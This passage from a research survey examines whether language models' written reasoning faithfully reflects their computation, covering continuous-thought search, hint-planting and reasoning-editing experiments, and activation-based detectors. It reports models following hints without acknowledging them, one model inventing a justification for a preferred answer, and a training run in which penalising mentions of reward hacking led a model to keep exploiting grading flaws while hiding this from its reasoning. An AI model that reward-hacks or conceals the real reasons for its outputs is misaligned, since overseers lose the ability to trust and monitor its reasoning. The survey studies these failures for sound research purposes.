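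Another objection is that faithfulness may be too strict a standard, because people also rationalise their decisions. Barez and colleagues answer that professionals' claims can be checked against documents, and that researchers may inspect a model's activations in ways that would be unacceptable with a person's thoughts.

### Vectors that hold several paths at once

Researchers can rarely list all the routes behind an answer and compare them with the text. Models that reason in continuous thoughts are a simpler case. In a method called Coconut, the model's final vector becomes its next input without first being turned into a token. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that such a vector could in principle represent several possible next steps at once, like a search that follows many branches in parallel.

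Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a two-layer transformer can search in this way. The prompt lists arrows between points and names a starting point and two possible destinations, only one of which is reachable. In their construction, the thought after $c$ steps is

$$t_c=\frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}}\sum_{v\in V_c}u_v$$

where $V_c$ is the set of points reachable within $c$ steps and $u_v$ is the vector for point $v$.

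Suppose arrows lead from A to B and C, from B to D, and from C to E, and the possible destinations are E and F. Apart from scaling, the model's thoughts are A, then A + B + C, then A + B + C + D + E. At each step, the model attends to the arrows that start from a point in its current thought and adds the points they lead to. An MLP block then removes weak signals and gives the remaining points equal weight. The model chooses E because the final thought contains E but not F.

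The number of steps needed is at most the diameter of the graph, which is the greatest distance between connected points. The best known method for a transformer of fixed depth with written tokens needs on the order of $n^2$ steps for $n$ points, although nobody has proved that so many are necessary.

If this model also wrote "A, C, E", the text would be incomplete, because the search included B and D. But removing B and D from the thoughts would still leave E as the answer, so the text would contain everything that mattered. If there were also an arrow from B to E, the model would have two routes to E, and removing either B or C after the first step would still leave E as the answer. "A, C, E" would then omit a route that was active and sufficient, which is the situation Barez and colleagues describe. A longer text could fix this by listing both routes.

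Zhu and colleagues use "superposition" in a different sense, borrowed from quantum mechanics, for a vector that contains several candidates at once. In their construction, the vectors for the points are at right angles, so they don't interfere, and there are at least as many dimensions as points. Superposition in the sense of *Toy Models of Superposition* requires more features than dimensions, and finding one kind in a model is not evidence of the other.

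Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer model on problems that took three or four steps, and it solved nearly all of them with continuous thoughts. The same model with written steps solved about 75%, where guessing would give 50%, and a 12-layer model with written steps solved 83%. As the theory predicted, the continuous thoughts resembled the vectors of reachable points much more than those of unreachable ones. The model learned this pattern even though its training data showed only one correct path per problem.

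### Whether pretrained models use them

These results came from a small model trained from scratch. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) compared such models with language models pretrained on ordinary text and then fine-tuned to use continuous thoughts. The paper measured accuracy on similar search problems with the thoughts present and with them removed.

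| Model | Accuracy with thoughts | Accuracy without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M, fine-tuned | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, fine-tuned | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 layers, from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| 12 layers, from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |

The fine-tuned models hardly depended on their thoughts. In fine-tuned GPT-2, the final answer already dominated at the first step, so the model had apparently found it in a single pass and kept it through the later steps. In the two-layer model trained from scratch, the thoughts gave the most weight to the correct next point but also some to neighbours that led nowhere, as a parallel search would. Removing these thoughts left accuracy far below the 50% expected from guessing between two destinations, so it probably disrupted the model in other ways too.

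Two other studies support this conclusion for fine-tuned models. The original work on Coconut included a case study that seemed to show a tree search. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) points out that the top-ranked point in that example was the model's final answer, which suggests that the model had reached that answer early. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) concludes that continuous thoughts mainly serve as placeholders and that any gains from them may come from shortcuts.

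Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches models to commit to one token. When they gave Pythia-1B an equal mixture of several tokens, its predictions narrowed sharply in the last layers. The narrowing developed gradually over pretraining and did not appear in the same network with random weights. Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because small models that first learned to write out their steps still kept several candidates in their continuous thoughts.

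The model's width also matters. Among models with about 15 million parameters, one with two layers and 768 dimensions reached 96.0% accuracy with its thoughts and 30.9% without them. Another, with 12 layers and 320 dimensions, reached 72.4% with its thoughts and 70.0% without them, so it barely used them.

The fine-tuned models' intermediate thoughts contribute almost nothing to the answer, which violates causal relevance rather than completeness. The thoughts show little sign of a search, so the problem isn't that one stated path would leave out other branches. This evidence comes from models with at most 1.7 billion parameters on artificial puzzles, and it covers only what the models pass from one step to the next. The models may still compare several paths within the single pass that finds the answer, and removing the thoughts wouldn't reveal this.

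## Experiments that alter or test the written reasoning

In most tests of written reasoning, the experimenter changes the prompt or the reasoning text and checks whether the answer changes too, without examining the model's internal computations. These tests are easy enough to repeat thousands of times, unlike attribution graphs, but their results are often harder to interpret than they seem.

### Planting a cause in the prompt

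In one type of experiment, researchers put a known influence into the prompt and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always in the same position, such as B, and then asked them further questions. According to Barez and colleagues, the models often picked the favoured letter but never mentioned the pattern in their explanations, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

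Later tests used explicit hints. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) examined questions on which a hint had changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When the prompt offered an answer obtained through unauthorized access or similar means, Anthropic reports rates of 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1. Written reasoning that left out the hint was substantially longer on average than reasoning that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

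Newer models vary widely in how often they acknowledge a hint that influenced their answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, about 29% of the hinted runs. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its influenced answers, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9%. Training method and model family predicted the acknowledgment rate better than size did.

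The rate depends heavily on who or what reads the texts, so it would be risky to conclude from these figures that models have become more open since 2025. In a companion paper, Young (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 texts and got rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints in which the user suggests an answer, agreement between classifiers was as low as a kappa of 0.06, barely better than chance.

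How often models acknowledge a hint also depends on the type of hint. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A keyword search in Young's study found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking texts but only 28.6% of the answers shown afterwards, so a user who sees only the answer misses most of them. Young suggests that the models recognize the influence and suppress it. A simpler possibility is that a long thinking text mentions almost everything in the prompt, including hints the model dismisses.

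A low admission rate can also seem worse than it is if the model rarely follows hints. Dhoot, in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, separates how often a model follows hints from how often it admits to doing so. For example, a model that follows 40% of hints and admits to 80% of those follows a hint without admitting it on 8% of prompts, while a model that follows 5% and admits to only 20% of those does so on 4%.

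Dhoot tested 11 models from six families. The models followed simple hints without acknowledging them at a rate well above the baseline, but followed hints that required a calculation at close to the baseline rate. In one response to a simple hint, Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the answer should be A and then wrote, "Let me reconsider the biology to justify D."

### Editing the reasoning

Other tests change the model's written reasoning but not the prompt. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short to test whether the model still needed the remaining steps, and inserted mistakes to test whether the answer followed the content. They also paraphrased the reasoning to test whether the answer depended on the exact wording, and replaced it with dots to test whether the text mattered at all. The answers depended on the text substantially more in some tasks than in others.

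If a model gives the same answer after its written reasoning is altered, there are at least three possible explanations. Suppose a question asks how many pens there are in 3 boxes of 24 plus 10 loose pens. The model writes "3 × 24 = 72", and an experimenter changes the 72 to 75. If the model still answers 82 rather than 85, one of the following may have happened.

| Explanation | How the unedited run reached 82 | What happened after the edit |
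|---|---|---|
| The step was unused | From the question alone | The model ignored 75, as it had ignored 72 |
| Another route took over | From the written 72, perhaps with help from the question | A route that reads the question outweighed or replaced the damaged one |
| The model recomputed the step | From the written 72 | The model multiplied 3 by 24 again |

The written 72 helped cause the original answer in the last two cases but not in the first. Removing an attention head raises the same problem, because a backup head can keep the output unchanged. Researchers can freeze a backup head at its original output, but they can't freeze the rest of the model by editing the text.

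A changed answer also gives limited evidence about the original reasoning. If the model answers 85, the written number can affect its answer, but the model may not have needed the original number. The edit inserted a false statement as if the model had written it, and the model may have followed that statement as it might follow a hint.

A version of this experiment sometimes occurs without intervention, when a model makes an error in its written reasoning and then doesn't carry it forward. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that wrongly calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 but later uses 13 when adding up the sides, without mentioning the correction. A reader can see that the text leaves something out, but can't tell from it what the model did instead.

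### When a wrong step changes the answer

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used edits like these to measure how the role of the text changes with the difficulty of the task. They took questions that Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT had answered correctly in at least three written steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The alterations included changed numbers, reversed conclusions and confident assertions of a wrong answer. A language model then sorted the 21,238 resulting continuations into three types.

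| Questions | Accuracy before any edit | Ignored the error | Openly corrected it | Followed it to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The last column is the reliable one, because two people who independently labelled 500 continuations agreed in every case on whether the model had followed the error. The boundary between ignoring and correcting an error was much less stable. Among continuations that hadn't followed the error, the share classed as ignoring it ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the instructions given to the language model that sorted them. So the text gives little help in telling whether the model left a step unused or recomputed it.

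The three rows aren't directly comparable, because only the school maths questions had altered numbers or operators. Jia and Mu therefore added the missing combinations of task and error. Verbal errors misled the model on 6.5% of the school maths continuations, while altered numbers misled it on 64.5% of the continuations for a harder arithmetic task. Across all the results, the task accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of error for 0.8%.

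That breakdown probably understates how much the kind of error matters. On the same harder arithmetic task, verbal errors misled the model in at most 24.2% of cases, so changing the kind of error raised the rate by a factor of at least 2.7. Difficulty also matters when the kind of error stays the same, since each of the five verbal errors misled the model more often on hard reasoning than on knowledge questions, by 12 to 24 percentage points.

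The model may need its written steps on harder tasks, but its answers there are also less certain, and a small change can alter an answer that is only slightly more probable than the alternatives. Yavuz's neuron experiments had a similar problem, since successful subsets of neurons were more common when the model's answer was uncertain. Jia and Mu acknowledge that their measure doesn't separate the difficulty of a task from the model's competence at it.

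The pattern also held in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It was weaker in a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which followed fewer errors overall.

These results seem to conflict with those of Yanda Chen and colleagues, whose models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, with relative drops of 44% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 32% for DeepSeek-R1. But the two studies varied different kinds of difficulty. A hint that gives the answer requires no written work, however hard the question is, so the model can use it without mentioning it. Some of Dhoot's hints required calculation, which made the hints themselves hard to use. Whether a hint's influence appears in the text probably depends more on how hard the hint is to use than on how hard the question is.

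### Hints that act through text that omits them

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test is too narrow. They reproduced the usual result in three small models, where at least 80% of the chains of thought failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer. They then applied two other tests to the chains of thought that had failed.

One test replaces the whole reasoning text with three dots and counts the text as faithful if the answer changes. More than 20% of the failed texts passed this test in many settings, and the highest rate was 60%, for Llama-3.2-3B with a hint made of black squares beside the answer. The other test trains the model to forget one written step at a time, then asks for the answer again without any reasoning. In Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the texts that this test could assess passed. Gemma 3 4B did better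 on the dots test and worse on the forgetting test, so these two tests also disagree with each other.

A text passes the forgetting test if any one of its steps matters, so a long text can pass easily. Passing the test with dots shows that the text affected the answer, but a text full of invented arguments could do that too. Passing either test is evidence that the text has some connection to the answer, but doesn't show that it describes the real reasons.

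The third argument is the rise in faithful@k as the number of samples grows. If $n$ of the 128 texts sampled for a question end in the hinted answer and $c$ of the $n$ mention the hint, the probability that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen texts mentions it is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over questions. The paper's claim that a larger budget raises mentions of the hint to as much as 90% refers to this probability with 16 texts, so the extra budget paid for more texts, not longer ones. If a model mentions the hint in just 13% of its texts on every question, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is already $1-0.87^{16}$, or about 89%. A figure near 90% is therefore compatible with a model that leaves the hint out of almost nine texts in ten.

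Zaman and Srivastava reply that such random honesty should also have raised the figure for black squares and metadata, which barely moved. But even a real increase looks small when the starting rate is very low. If each text has a 0.5% chance of being honest, the chance that at least one of 16 texts is honest is only about 8%.

Another reason for doubt is that the judge often disagreed with human labels. Only 36% of the texts it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of those that did. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots and forgetting tests on texts without any of the hint's words, and their conclusions held. False positives affect the sampling result more, because each additional sample is another chance for one. If a judge wrongly marks 5% of texts that don't mention the hint, and its errors are independent, it would mark at least one of 16 such texts 56% of the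 time.

Their best evidence comes from separating two paths by which a hint can affect the answer. It can act directly from the prompt, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Let $x$ be the plain question and $x_h$ the question with the hint, and let $c$ and $c_h$ be the reasoning texts the model writes for each. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, the two effects are

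$$\text{direct}=\mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x_h,c)-p_h(x,c)\big],\qquad \text{indirect}=\mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c)\big]$$

For example, suppose a model gives the hinted answer with probability 0.10 when it sees the question without the hint, followed by the reasoning it wrote for that version. Adding the hint but keeping the same reasoning raises the probability to 0.35, a direct effect of 0.25. Leaving the hint out but using the reasoning the model wrote with the hint present raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.40, an indirect effect of 0.30.

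When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably above zero in all three small models on all three question sets, even though the inserted texts never acknowledged the hint. It sometimes exceeded the direct effect. The direct effect was usually larger for hints in metadata, which simply give the answer, while the indirect effect was usually larger for black squares.

This is strong evidence that reasoning can pass on an influence it doesn't mention, and it counts against the view that models always settle on an answer before writing their reasoning. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* takes a similar position, and suggests that models may omit a hint because mentioning it brings no benefit. But the indirect effect doesn't make the text accurate, because a text that invents biology to justify D will also raise the probability of D when inserted after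 the question without the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava also concede that their sampling measure can't distinguish between two cases. In the first, a model uses several routes, only one of which involves the hint, and writes about another. In the second, it uses a single route that depends on the hint but doesn't mention the hint. More samples would be expected to reveal the hint in both cases. This limit is directly relevant to the argument that one text can describe only one route.

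### How training can make a model ignore its own steps

In a language model, nobody knows in advance which of the two paths training will favour. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied this in small transformers that learn a two-step sum. All numbers wrap around at 97. A typical example is

$$2\times9-19\;\rightarrow\;18-19\;\rightarrow\;96$$

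The model can get 96 by doing the one subtraction in the written step, or by working out the original expression, which also requires a multiplication. To find out which it does, the experimenters replace the 18 with a random number. If the step becomes 30 − 19, a model that relies on the step answers 11, and a model that skips it still answers 96.

Some of the two million training examples had a wrong number in the question and others had a wrong number in the written step, but the final answer was always correct for the original sum. Errors in the written steps therefore made the question a better guide to the answer, and errors in the questions made the written steps a better guide.

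When few written steps were wrong, the trained models relied on them almost completely. Above a threshold error rate, which depended on how often the questions were wrong, the models quickly began to ignore the steps. At some intermediate noise levels, a single model learned the format, then learned to follow the steps, then used both the steps and the question while its uncertainty temporarily rose, and finally skipped the steps.

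Even when the training data contained no errors, so that the question and the written steps each predicted every answer perfectly, the models followed the steps. Wang, Alazali and Zhong attribute this to a preference for simpler rules. As evidence, they report that models ignored their steps less when a third operation in the question made the steps harder to skip. This is consistent with Jia and Mu's finding that models follow written errors more on difficult tasks.

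The experiment shows that transformers with the same architecture can learn either to rely on the text they write or to bypass it, depending on their training data. It is uncertain how far this applies to language models, because the networks in the experiment have three layers and write only one intermediate step.

### Penalising what the model writes

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that penalized reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. The penalty also put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning.

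According to the results quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

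In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, although the result comes from one small run. The reasoning became a worse guide to the model's behaviour without any change in architecture, so someone who tested the model before this training would have trusted its reasoning too much afterwards. Conversely, Zaman and Srivastava worry that a model rewarded for mentioning planted hints could learn to pass the hint test without reporting its other reasons any better.

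### Comparing the text with internal states

Some researchers look for unfaithful reasoning in the model's activations. *Bypassing the Rationale* uses activation patching to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. It replaces the internal states at the positions of the reasoning text and checks whether this damages the answer more than replacing matched states elsewhere.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, train a classifier to detect whether written reasoning is faithful. They translate the model's internal states into words. For each layer, they measure how small changes in the residual stream alter the final layer, average this over many texts, and use the result to work out which words a state makes the model more likely to produce. They then take pairs of reasoning texts for the same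 question, one labelled faithful and one unfaithful, and look for words that distinguish the internal states behind them. The classifier, a simple one, uses how strongly these words appear in the internal states at each layer and stage of the reasoning.

The detector's balanced accuracy, averaged over five sets of questions, was 0.749 for a Qwen3 model and 0.737 for Llama 3.1, where guessing would score 0.5. The best competing methods reached 0.655 and 0.644. A language model that judged only the text averaged about 0.575 on Qwen3's reasoning, so the activations contain information about these labels that such a judge misses.

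The detector isn't yet accurate enough to trust on a single text. If 100 of 1,000 texts were unfaithful and it classified 75% of each kind correctly, it would flag 75 unfaithful texts and 225 faithful ones, so three out of four flags would be wrong. The detector also learns whatever the labels measure, and a pattern that separates the two groups may not be part of what caused the answer.

Jia and Mu found that simple classifiers could predict well above chance, from Gemma's activations, whether the model would ignore, correct or follow an error. But across 11,556 trials, pushing the activations along the direction that one of these classifiers used didn't reliably change which of the three the model did. Pushing along eight directions at once changed the outcome in about a quarter of the cases in which the model had followed the error.

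### Questions that need internal evidence

Tests from outside are enough for some claims about written reasoning and can't settle others.

| Claim | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|
| A planted hint changed the answer | Runs with and without the hint |
| The text leaves out that hint | Careful reading, with human checks on any automated judge |
| A wrong written step can mislead the model | Editing the step |
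| The text can pass on a hint's influence | Inserting the hinted text after the plain question |
| The model used a particular step in the unedited run | Internal interventions on that run, with possible substitutes held fixed |
| A second route was active alongside the one described | Internal measurements of both routes, then removing each and both |

Written reasoning may be coherent and free of visible errors even when the model used a hidden shortcut, but Barez and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that only internal access can detect one. If a researcher suspects that a model has memorized an answer, changing the numbers in the question may expose it. But this test only shows how the model handles the new question. The model may have recalled the original answer, calculated it, or done both. Finding out would require a trace of the original run, like the one that showed Claude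 3.5 Haiku working backwards from a user's answer.
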